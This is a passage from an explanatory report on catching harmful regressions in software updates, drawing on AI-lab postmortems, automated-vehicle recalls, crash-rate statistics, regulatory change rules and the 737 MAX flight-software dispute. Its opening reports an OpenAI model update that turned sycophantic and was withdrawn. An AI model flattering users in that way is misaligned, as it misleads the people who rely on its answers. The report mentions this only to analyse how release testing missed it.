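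OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Most of the automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI, which had expected "a fairly subtle update", relied on the favourable results. It completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. It now says it will let concerns like the testers' block a release even when the measurements look good.

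The testers had noticed a difference they could not yet explain or quantify, and further investigation might have found the problem. But OpenAI does not report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out harmless, so this case does not show how reliable their unease is.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes faults in the software that runs its Claude models, not in retraining. One fault initially sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong type of server. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic later raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Another fault began with a mismatch in numerical precision, which could make the system discard the most likely next word. When engineers corrected the mismatch and removed an earlier workaround, they exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had hidden.

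Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and partly because the results were too noisy. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar failure in April 2026. An instruction to keep answers short passed several weeks of testing with no regressions. After users complained about the quality of Claude's work, Anthropic ran broader evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

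## Recalls, rollbacks and crash statistics from vehicles in service

Automated vehicle companies also discover some regressions only after release. In the United States, a manufacturer that decides its product has a safety defect files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. A recall for a software fault usually means a wireless update rather than a workshop visit. The reports are useful evidence about updates because they list the affected software versions and give a dated history. However, the companies write the reports themselves, and the reports cover only faults that someone noticed and considered serious enough to file.

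### Faults that a release introduced

Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 of FSD Beta, its driver-assistance software, to owners with early access. By the next morning, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the release had introduced a communication fault between the car's two computer chips. If a car woke from a parked mode in which one chip was asleep, the chips could lose contact, and the neural networks that process video then ran less regularly. This could make the software calculate a negative speed for another vehicle and trigger the warning or the brakes.

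Tesla withdrew the release within hours. It returned cars to an earlier version, turned off their collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, or both. As with the A320 rollback, the response could remove a safety function along with the fault. By that evening, engineers could reproduce the fault reliably. They tested a corrected release overnight, could not reproduce the fault in it, and began sending it to cars on Monday morning. The fault affected 11,728 cars and led to 39 customer reports, but Tesla knew of no crashes. Because the fault depended on how the car had been parked, a regression test that began with both chips awake would probably have missed it.

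Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, took ten weeks to discover a fault that appeared only after a rarer sequence of events. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes an error, introduced in a release on 12 January 2023, in predicting the movement of articulated buses, which have a front and a rear section joined by a pivot. The error mattered only if the car first detected both sections, the rear one then completely hid the front one, and the bus slowed down close to the car within a few seconds. The software could then treat the hidden front section as still moving and predict that the rear would follow it. Because of this error, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco braked too late on 23 March and hit the back of a bus.

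Cruise updated all 300 affected systems two days later. It finished its investigation, which included evaluating the update, on 29 March, so at least part of that evaluation came after the release. Cruise concluded that the same situation would not cause another collision, but did not describe the tests behind this conclusion.

Waymo's school-bus fault arose when a new prediction method interacted with an older feature. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that change, the software could treat a car that was stopping for a school bus as blocking the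 bus, and make the car drive on while the lights were still flashing.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 8 km/h for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. They began installing a fix on 5 November, 11 weeks after the date of the release, and had updated all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It reported that validation of the fix was successful but gave no details.

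These three faults are true regressions, because each company could name the release that introduced the behaviour and explain the mechanism. Testing Waymo's old and new versions against a simulated stopped school bus might have revealed the difference before release. An average score over ordinary driving would hardly have changed, because cars rarely encounter stopped school buses.

### Whether the school-bus fix worked

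Incidents with school buses continued. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo dated 24 November 2025, noted that Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents, some presumably from before the fix. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

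A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo completed the update. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

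Even if most incidents came after the fix, the fix may still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and the period after it was longer. If there were 12 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix and 20 in the 20 weeks after it, for example, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate fell by a third. A fair comparison needs the number of stopped school buses the cars met in each period, which also depends on school holidays and fleet size.

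Incidents that look alike can have different causes. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car's system prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published this preliminary account, but an assessor who counted the event as a failure of the November fix might be attributing a person's mistake to the software.

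### Faults that may have been there all along

The software versions that a recall covers can suggest whether an update introduced the fault. The school-bus recall covers software from the release of 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) has no starting release and covers all fifth-generation software before the release of 7 November 2024. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. It covers the fifth and sixth generations of the system, so a single recent update is an unlikely cause.

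Waymo's problems with closed freeway lanes also seem to date back several years, since its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers software from March 2022 to May 2026. In April 2026, Waymo recorded six events in Phoenix in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. In May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

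Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again that autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo halted freeway rides across the country. It then issued a recall that appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a software fix in late November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

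Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over how its cars behave at intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car had been following an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. The company had finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

Neither account of the November recalls identifies a release that introduced the fault. Going by the dates, the autumn freeway incidents could be the old problem, only partly corrected in June, or a new one that the June update caused. Engineers could distinguish the two by testing the earlier software in the autumn scenarios. If both versions fail, the fault is old, and testers need an independent rule such as "never enter a closed lane" to detect it.

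Developers can also introduce an unacceptable behaviour on purpose. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* dates the release that introduced its "rolling stop" function to 20 October 2020. Tesla decided to disable the function in January 2022, after meetings with NHTSA. Its engineers could explain the behaviour because they had designed it, so a policy of investigating only unexplained differences would not have stopped it.

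### Small errors that took months to explain

In 2017, developers at comma.ai, which makes openpilot, knew for months that their driving model tended to keep slightly to the right, but they had no satisfactory explanation. They eventually traced most of the drift to gyroscopes, sensors that measure rotation.

The developers trained the model to predict a car's future path, and they used gyroscope readings to work out the paths in their training data. Gyroscopes usually have a small constant error, called a bias. The device's software corrected this bias when the car was stationary at the start of a drive, but did not correct it again after the device warmed up and the bias changed. Heat affected every device in much the same way, so the errors did not average out across the training data, and the model learned to steer slightly to the right.

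Comparing one version with the next would have shown little if both had learned from the same biased recordings. A metamorphic relation might have helped, such as the expectation that mirroring the camera images from left to right also mirrors the steering. A model with a constant rightward bias would violate it by steering too far right on both the original and the mirrored images. Real roads are not symmetrical, so a slight departure would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of a fault.

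In October 2020, drivers complained that openpilot was crossing the inner lane line on bends. Every example came from a long bend at night. The headlights lit a patch of the painted line, and the patch's edges moved with the car. The software that reconstructed the car's path treated these edges as fixed points on the road, which biased the paths in the training data towards the inside of the bend. The developers corrected the reconstruction and retrained the model.

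A hardware change caused another problem. When a phone speeds up or slows down, its camera lens can shift and lose focus. Comma.ai had written an algorithm to compensate for this on one model of phone, then later switched to another model without checking whether the algorithm still suited it. The new phones didn't need the algorithm, and it blurred their images.

These cases are a good reason to record small unexplained differences, even if they look harmless. The rightward drift came from an error in the training data, which could have affected every later model trained on the same data. But like the accident cases, these cases don't show how often such differences matter.

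### Tracing an event to a release

Engineers can investigate whether an update caused an event by replaying the event on earlier releases. They start with the release the car was running. If the replay does not reproduce what the car did, the recording or the simulator lacks something important, and results from other releases mean little. If it does, they try an older release that they believe is sound. If the older release behaves correctly, they test the one halfway between the two, and keep halving the range. Four replays are enough to search 16 releases for the one in which the behaviour first appeared, provided that the behaviour persisted in every later release.

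The engineers can then restore the old version of one module at a time. In Waymo's case, either restoring the old prediction method or removing the older feature that cleared the way for priority vehicles should have kept the car stationary at the school bus. Replay can therefore identify the change that exposed a fault, but engineers may have several ways to correct it.

The same method can test whether a newer release would have prevented a crash. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes a Cruise car turning left across oncoming traffic. A speeding vehicle was approaching in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, and the software predicted that this vehicle would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked hard, but the other vehicle went straight and hit it. Cruise concluded that the software it released a month later would have chosen a different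 path and avoided the collision.

That conclusion depends on what the other driver would have done, which engineers cannot learn from a recording once the two versions act differently. In the left turn, the other driver might have braked or swerved in response to a different path. At a school bus, the decision to drive on is itself the fault, so engineers can observe it before the replay departs far from the recording.

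If a fault appears in only one replay in five, there is an 11% chance that ten replays of a faulty release will all look clean. The engineers would then mistakenly search for the cause among later releases.

A replay also needs every input that affected the decision. For the Austin event in January 2026, this includes the remote assistant's answer. If earlier releases also drove past the bus after receiving "No", the latest update would not be the cause. For Tesla's braking fault, the replay would have to begin with one chip asleep.

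A corrected version may handle the recorded event but still fail in a slightly different one. Testers could check Cruise's bus fix by varying how long the rear section hides the front one, how hard the bus brakes and how closely the car follows. If the fix works only near the recorded values, the underlying fault may remain.

### How many crashes reveal a worse version

Crash statistics could show that an update is worse even if nobody can explain any individual crash, but only after far more driving than most releases accumulate.

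Suppose two versions drive the same distance and have about n crashes each. By chance alone, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two counts varies with a standard deviation of about √(2/n). Developers might use a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real increase. The logarithm of the true ratio then has to be 1.645 + 0.842, or about 2.49, standard deviations above zero. If the updated version's crash rate is r times the reference version's, this gives

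n ≈ 2 × 2.49² ÷ (ln r)² ≈ 12.4 ÷ (ln r)²

The table assumes that the reference version has one crash per million miles. NHTSA's *Investigation PE25013* estimated that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in autumn 2025. The last column uses that pace and assumes that one version drives all the miles.

| Increase in crash rate | Crashes needed per version (average) | Miles needed per version | Time at two million miles a week |
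|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 26 | 17 million | 9 weeks |
| 50% | 75 | 60 million | 30 weeks |
| 10% | 1,360 | 1.3 billion | More than 12 years |

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Even if Waymo had split those miles equally between only two software versions, a comparison could reliably detect only an increase of about a third in the crash rate. Detecting a 10% increase would take almost ten times as many miles across the two versions. Detecting the same increases in serious crashes that are ten times as rare would take ten times the distance.

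The Waymo software release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about seven weeks, or roughly 14 million miles, before the company began to replace it. If the release had also raised the overall crash rate by 10%, a comparison with the previous version over an equal distance would have had about an 8% chance of detecting the increase, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm.

A rise in one particular kind of event is often easier to detect. Waymo noticed the school-bus problem because its cars were passing buses more often, even though there were still no related collisions. Suppose a fleet passes no stopped school buses in the weeks before an update and five in an equal period afterwards. If the update had no effect, the chance that all five would fall in the later period is one in 32. But a developer who tracks 100 kinds of event, each with five cases, should expect about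 three such alarms by chance. The comparison would also mislead if the earlier period fell in the school holidays.

A single event is not enough to estimate a rate precisely, even when a company knows how often the situation arises. Cruise reported one crash like the left-turn collision in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be from about one in 22,000 to one in five million. To show with 95% confidence that the new release had a rate below one in 123,560, Cruise would have needed about 370,000 turns without such a crash.

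### What a pooled crash rate hides

Companies often publish crash rates that combine many software versions. Waymo's analysis of those 270 million miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and Rivers cites a company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. These results are good evidence that the service as a whole has been safer than human driving, but they do not show whether a particular update made it less safe.

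The school-bus release was in wide use for seven weeks, which account for only about 5% of the miles in the analysis. If that release had doubled the rate of injury crashes, Waymo's overall advantage over human drivers would have fallen from 82% to 81%.

A change in where the cars drive can also hide a regression. In the following invented example, an update makes the software 10% worse on both city streets and freeways, just as the company expands its freeway service:

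| | Reference version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles, city streets | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Crashes per million miles, freeways | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Share of miles on city streets | 90% | 60% |
| Crashes per million miles, overall | 1.85 | 1.54 |

The overall crash rate falls by 17%, although the updated version has a higher crash rate on both kinds of road. A developer could avoid this error by comparing the versions separately on each kind of road. But each comparison would then include fewer crashes, so a small regression would be even harder to detect.

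### Carrying confidence over from the old version

These calculations use no prior information about each new version. But an updated version usually shares most of its design with a predecessor that has driven millions of miles. Bayesian methods, which combine new data with a stated prior belief, can use the predecessor's driving record.

The software-reliability researchers Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini have studied how far a record of safe operation justifies confidence in the next period of operation. Kizito Salako, Strigini and Xingyu Zhao studied claims that a new system improves on an old one. In both cases, the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as a probability that the new version is no worse. The researchers then calculate the result for the least favourable detailed beliefs consistent with those statements.

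Some confidence in an old version can carry over to a new one. Suppose the old version's record gives 95% confidence that its crash rate is below a certain limit, and the assessor is 90% sure that the new version is no worse. The new version can exceed the limit only if the old version already did or the new one is worse. These have chances of 5% and 10%, so the chance that at least one is true is at most 15%. The assessor can therefore be at least 85% confident in the new version before it has driven at all. However, more driving with the old version can never raise this guaranteed minimum above 90%.

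Safe driving by the new version can then justify further driving. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the version cannot cause a certain kind of accident, and it completes a trial period without one. Let x be the chance that a version with the fault would also have completed the trial safely. The chance of another safe period of the same length is then

(0.9 + 0.1x²) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1x)

This is at least 97%, whatever the value of x, because a very dangerous version would probably have had an accident already, and a version with only a slight fault would probably complete the next period without one. The minimum is 99.6% for a further period one tenth as long. This supports increasing driving gradually, but not a claim about the next billion miles.

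Prior belief helps less when the possible regression is small. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that an update has left the crash rate unchanged, and thinks the rate is otherwise r times as high. Suppose also that the new version keeps crashing at the old rate of one per million miles. Each million miles then multiplies the odds that the rate is unchanged by e^(r − 1) ÷ r. The assessor's confidence reaches 99% after about 8 million miles if the alternative is a doubled rate, about 25 million if it is a 50% increase, and about 510 million if it is a 10% increase. These distances are shorter than those in the earlier table, but the last is still almost twice Waymo's total.

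The result also depends on whether the initial 90% is justified. A developer's expectation that an update will help is weak evidence, because developers expect this of most releases, including those they later withdraw. Airbus developed the L104 software to improve safety, and all 12 retrained planners in the *ContinualDrive* experiment scored worse in closed loop than the original.

A developer's record with similar updates is better evidence. But even if the last 40 updates caused no regression, the true regression rate could be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 consecutive updates without a regression, or almost six years of weekly releases. Any unnoticed regression would make the record look better than it was. An unusually large change, such as a new prediction method, may also have little in common with earlier updates.

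An update can also be unacceptable even if it is no worse overall. Waymo's August 2025 release may have had a lower crash rate than its predecessor, but cars running it drove past stopped school buses. An assessor who relies on the belief that an update is no worse therefore has to specify whether this refers to the total crash rate or to the car's behaviour in particular situations.

### Releasing an update in stages

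Developers can limit the harm from an undetected regression by installing an update on only part of the fleet at first. Waymo's school-bus fix reached its vehicles in stages over 12 days. If 1% of a fleet that drives two million miles a week receives an update, those cars drive 20,000 miles in the first week. A fault that occurs once every 10,000 miles has an 86% chance of appearing in that time, compared with only 2% for a fault that occurs once every million miles.

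Tesla's braking fault was common enough that a small trial could have revealed it. There were 39 reports from 11,728 cars, or about one for every 300 cars. If each report came from a different car, a trial with 900 cars would have had about a 95% chance of producing at least one report in the same time. Cruise's bus fault was much rarer. Cruise's 300 systems drove for ten weeks before the only collision, so at that rate a trial with 30 cars would have taken almost two years on average to produce a collision.

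Staged release also allows a better comparison of the old and new software, because both versions are on the road at the same time, in the same weather and the same part of the school year. This works only if the developer assigns cars to the two versions at random within each operating area. If the updated cars all start in a quiet suburb, their crash rate may look low because of the roads rather than the software.

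Releasing an update to a small group of cars first can reduce the number of people exposed to a rare fault, even if the group is too small to reveal it. But the developer has to decide when to expand the release, and a week without crashes is very weak evidence against a slight increase in risk. Expanding because nothing has gone wrong is more reasonable if the cars have already encountered the situations the update was most likely to affect.

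### Counting near misses

Near misses provide more data than crashes. If they are 100 times as common, detecting a 10% increase takes about 13 million miles per version instead of 1.3 billion. At Waymo's pace in autumn 2025, a fleet running a single version could cover that distance in less than seven weeks. Near misses are also relevant to judging a small delay in braking, because such a delay turned near misses into collisions in the earlier fleet example.

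A change in near misses does not always come with a similar change in crashes. An update that makes a car brake earlier and harder could prevent collisions but cause more sudden stops, so a developer who counted hard braking would think the car had become less safe. A car that fails to detect a rare object might have no more near misses than before and then hit the object without braking.

Distance-based measures also miss some dangerous violations. A car that passes a stopped school bus when no child is crossing may stay several metres from everyone. Developers have to count such events separately, by checking whether the car broke the traffic rule.

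A company can check whether near misses predict crashes by comparing past versions of its software. If they do, the versions with more near misses per mile should also have had more crashes per mile. But crash counts for individual versions are usually too small to distinguish a slightly worse version from an unlucky one.

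## How regulators and developers decide whether a change needs new safety evidence

Crash records accumulate too slowly to show whether most updates are safe, so someone has to decide before release how much new evidence an update needs. Regulators in several industries have written criteria for this decision. Under nearly all of them, the company that made the change makes the first judgement.

### What sets off a new review

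UN Regulation 156 covers software updates to road vehicles in the EU, Japan and other places that accept UN vehicle approvals. It requires a manufacturer to assess whether each update affects a system that an authority has approved. The assessment also covers functions "not present, or enabled, when the vehicle was type approved". If an update affects an approved system, the manufacturer has to return to the authority, which can accept the existing approval or ask for new tests. For other updates, the authority relies on the manufacturer's process, which it audits and recertifies at least every three years.

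The trigger is whether an update affects an approved characteristic, regardless of how much the behaviour changes. The taxi's later braking might not affect any of these characteristics if the car still meets every written braking requirement. The regulation offers some protection against gradual change because the manufacturer has to compare the updated car with the car as approved, not with last month's software. Ten small changes to an approved characteristic would therefore count together, but there is no approved baseline for a behaviour that no regulation mentions.

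The UN's newer rules for automated driving systems, which a working party completed in draft in early 2026, instead require a manufacturer to present a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Authorities audit how the company manages safety, and the company reports how its vehicles perform in service. A change matters if it undermines part of the argument, which could include a slight loss of braking margin if the safety case made a claim about braking margin.

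California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars, and each permit specifies operating conditions such as areas, types of road and speeds. A company needs approval to extend those conditions, but not for each software release that stays within them. The DMV can also restrict a permit later for safety reasons, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. Under these rules, the DMV reviews a move to a new city, which a comparison of software versions would miss, but the company judges whether a retrained model is safe on streets the permit already covers.

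Aircraft rules come closest to classifying a change by its size, as measured by its effect. US regulations define a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. The manufacturer has to submit supporting data before the FAA approves a major change, but can get a minor change approved under a method the agency has already accepted, without submitting the data first.

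The FAA does consider past changes together when it decides which rules a changed design must meet. An old design can usually keep meeting the rules under which the agency first certified it unless a change is significant, which the FAA judges "in context with all previous relevant design changes". Even so, a manufacturer can extend a design for decades without a new type certificate. Boeing's first 737 was certified in 1967, and *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency approved the newest member of the family in October 2026 with an amended type certificate. The provision also concerns which edition of the rules applies, so it does not measure how much safety margin a series of software updates has used up.

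The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software in medical devices, including AI that reads scans. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". In its guidance, the FDA tells manufacturers to compare the changed device with the version it last cleared, so the comparison includes all the small changes made since then.

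Since 2022, US law has allowed an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests and acceptance limits for each one, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A retrained model that misses an acceptance limit, even slightly, falls outside the plan. The FDA therefore makes its main judgement before the updated version exists, and before anyone has a reason to explain away a disappointing result.

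The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. High-risk systems include some of those that manage road traffic. EU lawmakers moved to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. These requirements mostly do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU approval laws.

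| Rules | Who judges first | What sets off a review | Do small changes add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | Manufacturer, with audits | Effect on an approved system or function | Yes, for approved characteristics |
| UN draft for automated driving | Manufacturer, with audits | Effect on the safety case | Only if the safety case tracks them |
| California permits | DMV for new conditions, company for releases | Departure from permitted conditions | No |
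| US aircraft certification | Usually the manufacturer | Appreciable effect on airworthiness | Yes, when choosing which rules apply |
| US medical devices | Manufacturer, or the FDA through a plan | Significant effect on safety, or departure from the plan | Yes, since the last clearance |
| EU AI Act | Provider of the system | Unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Not explicitly |

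Most of these rules depend on the effects of a change, and none uses the size of a behavioural difference as its trigger. This is circular, because a manufacturer can hardly know whether a change has an appreciable effect on safety without testing it, but its judgement of that effect determines how much testing it has to show anyone else.

### Tracing what a change can affect

Developers use *change-impact analysis* to work out what a change could affect before they choose the tests. They start from the edited code and trace the functions that call it, the data it writes, and the requirements those functions help to meet. FAA guidance on software changes has also listed spare memory and processing time among the things to check. A function that takes five milliseconds longer than before can delay another function even if the two share no data.

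If Skeel's account of the Patriot failure is right, this kind of analysis could have prevented it, because a search for every place where the program converted time would have found the calls that engineers left unchanged. Waymo's school-bus fault would have been harder to catch. An engineer could have traced the new prediction method to the older feature that cleared the way for priority vehicles, but would still have had to think of school buses, for which the car should stay where it is.

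Tracing the effects of a change is least informative for retrained neural networks, because anything downstream of the network might change. It can still identify safeguards that limit the harm. If a separate controller caps how sharply the car can steer, for instance, the retrained network cannot exceed that cap. The engineer then needs evidence about the behaviours that no independent safeguard limits.

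### Renewing the safety case

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, centres on the safety case. After a change, the developer has to work out which claims and evidence it affects, then update the case. A change can invalidate evidence without making the product less safe. Suppose 500 simulated runs of the reference version support the claim that the taxi always stops at least a metre from a pedestrian who steps out. After a change to the software, the developer has to repeat those runs or give a reason to believe that they still apply.

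The standard sets no pass mark for safety, so the developer must choose and defend its own. It does call for *safety performance indicators*, measurements tied to particular claims. The taxi's developer might claim that fewer than one stop in 10,000 leaves a gap of less than half a metre. If fleet records show a higher rate, the claim is false and the safety case needs correcting, even if no one has been hurt. Such an indicator could reveal the later braking well before crash statistics did. But this works only if someone has chosen the right indicator, and a safety case built around pedestrians may contain no claim about school buses.

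Waymo has published more about its release decisions than most developers. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the company draws on industry standards but relies on its own combination of methods. One of the standards it discusses, SOTIF, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and concerns whether a system's intended behaviour is safe even when nothing has broken. Most harmful updates raise this problem because the updated software works as designed.

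In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò and colleagues (2025) draw on Waymo's experience to turn that definition into criteria for approving a release. They base approval on the risk that would remain after the candidate software is deployed. Reviewers weigh several criteria instead of a single average score, and the company needs a formal process for making the decision. This is a version of judging by consequence. The candidate is assessed on its own remaining risk, so it cannot pass merely by resembling its predecessor.

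A few months after the paper appeared, Waymo nevertheless released the version that drove past stopped school buses. This shows how much the process depends on which situations reviewers consider, though it does not discredit the criteria, since no process catches everything. Waymo also sets and applies the criteria itself, so outsiders can judge whether they are sensible but cannot check whether a particular release met them unless the company publishes the results.

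### The dispute over the 737 MAX's flight-management software

In autumn 2026, the FAA and several US airlines reached different practical conclusions about the same software. It runs on the 737's flight-management computer, which guides the aircraft along its planned route and manages climbs and descents through a function called vertical navigation (VNAV). GE Aerospace developed the software for Boeing, and the disputed versions are U14 and U14.1. Boeing began installing U14.1 on new aircraft in February 2022, according to Jirucha and Matyas (2026) in *Boeing Avionics Updates*.

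The fault can appear when pilots abandon a landing, climb away and then change the route stored in the computer. Johnsson (2026), in *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn't a safety hazard*, explains that the autopilot can then drop vertical navigation (VNAV) and revert to simpler pitch control. CBS News, in *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*, reports that the circumstances are rare and that the autopilot has to be engaged on a precision approach. Pilots can restore VNAV or continue by hand.

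TechSpot's *Southwest and United don't want Boeing's newest 737 MAX software* (2026) reports that Boeing learned of the fault from an airline in November 2024 but at first concluded that the airline's report did not meet its standard for a safety review. Boeing told other operators 21 months later, in late August 2026. By then the FAA had certified another model, the MAX 7, with the newer software. On 28 September the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, delayed approval of the MAX 10 "until we're satisfied that we don't have an issue here" (Pope, 2026, *FAA delays Boeing 737 MAX 10 certification over software*).

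#### The FAA's reasoning

A panel of FAA experts met on 2 October and found no safety concern, reasoning that pilots "retain full control of the aircraft" and that the cockpit indications are clear. On this view, the crew loses a convenience and knows that it has gone. The agency planned to alert operators with a bulletin, which The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet* describes as non-mandatory. The FAA said it would reconsider if new information emerged, and it certified the MAX 10 on 20 October.

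Some operating experience supported the finding. WestJet, a Canadian airline that uses the software, told Reuters that it had seen no related events in service and had procedures and training for such an event. Ostrower (2026), in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions*, writes that the glitch first surfaced in operation at WestJet, while The Jerusalem Post reports that it surfaced on a test flight. The accounts are consistent if the glitch surfaced on a test flight.

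A clean record is hard to interpret, though, without knowing how often crews met the conditions. Suppose an airline flies 50 aircraft with the software, each lands 1,500 times a year, and crews abandon one landing in 500. They would then abandon 300 landings in two years. If the fault appeared in none of them, it could still affect nearly one in 100 abandoned landings. TechSpot notes that Boeing did not know how many aircraft had the software, because airlines do not have to report when they update it.

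#### The airlines' reasoning

Alaska, American, Southwest and United were not flying the affected versions. Southwest and United had asked Boeing to deliver new aircraft with the earlier software. According to Ostrower, US airlines had avoided the newer versions for years because of numerous glitches, including the VNAV fault, and stayed with a version almost a decade old. The Jerusalem Post reports that they called the older U13 the "lesser of the two evils".

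They were also concerned about when VNAV is lost. After abandoning a landing, a crew has to climb from low altitude and follow a new route, perhaps in bad weather. The Daily Chronicle's *Boeing's 737 MAX software issue not a safety risk, but concerns linger* (2026) reports that some people in the industry worry about extra work for pilots preparing for a second attempt to land. Losing VNAV in level cruise would matter much less.

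An airline that stays with the old version goes without U14.1's fixes for text messages between pilots and controllers. The slides by Jirucha and Matyas also list U14 or later as a requirement for a newer flight-management computer. The older MAX 8 and MAX 9 can run either version, but The Jerusalem Post reports that the MAX 7 and MAX 10 run only on U14. An airline can therefore refuse the update on its present fleet, but it can't choose an older version for a MAX 10.

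#### Where they disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the FAA asked whether one fault makes the aircraft unsafe, while the airlines asked whether the new version as a whole was better than the one they had. The airlines could accept the FAA's answer and still reasonably prefer the old version. If ten glitches each added a manageable amount of work, a review of each glitch alone would pass all ten, but the crew might have to deal with two of them during the same abandoned landing.

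The old version also has the advantage that its faults are familiar. Bansal and colleagues showed in an experiment with an AI adviser, Marvin, that unfamiliar errors can outweigh a gain in accuracy. The effect may be weaker for pilots, because they train for known faults and Marvin's users could not, but the airlines' caution is not irrational.

How crews will respond remains uncertain, and Boeing's wrong assumptions about pilots' reactions to MCAS are a reason for care. The faults otherwise differ, since MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, whereas here the system stops guiding the aircraft and shows the crew that it has stopped. The FAA's conclusion therefore looks plausible, but a simulator comparison would strengthen it. Crews who expect nothing unusual would abandon a landing and change the route, once with U13 and once with U14. Investigators could measure how long the crews take to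 notice the change and how far they stray from their intended altitude. The FAA's public explanation cites no such measurement.

Boeing's August notice gave early 2028 as the planned date for a permanent fix, although the company was trying to bring that forward. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*, reports that Boeing has given operators procedures for handling the fault in the meantime. Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing* (2026) describes the company returning to the older software on aircraft for airlines that refuse the new one. In effect, these airlines rejected a difference that the regulator judged tolerable.

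### Arguments over the three policies

Each of the three policies for small differences faces a serious objection.

#### Investigating every difference

Reviewing every behavioural difference can take prohibitively long. Suppose a retrained model behaves differently in 2,000 of 10,000 scenarios, and four of those differences are dangerous. At 15 minutes each, one engineer would need 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks, to review them all. Reviewers would also see about 500 harmless differences for every dangerous one. People who keep finding nothing tend to look less carefully, so they may approve the dangerous differences along with the rest. And if the update contains a fix that would prevent one injury crash a month, delaying it 12 weeks for review would allow about three such crashes.

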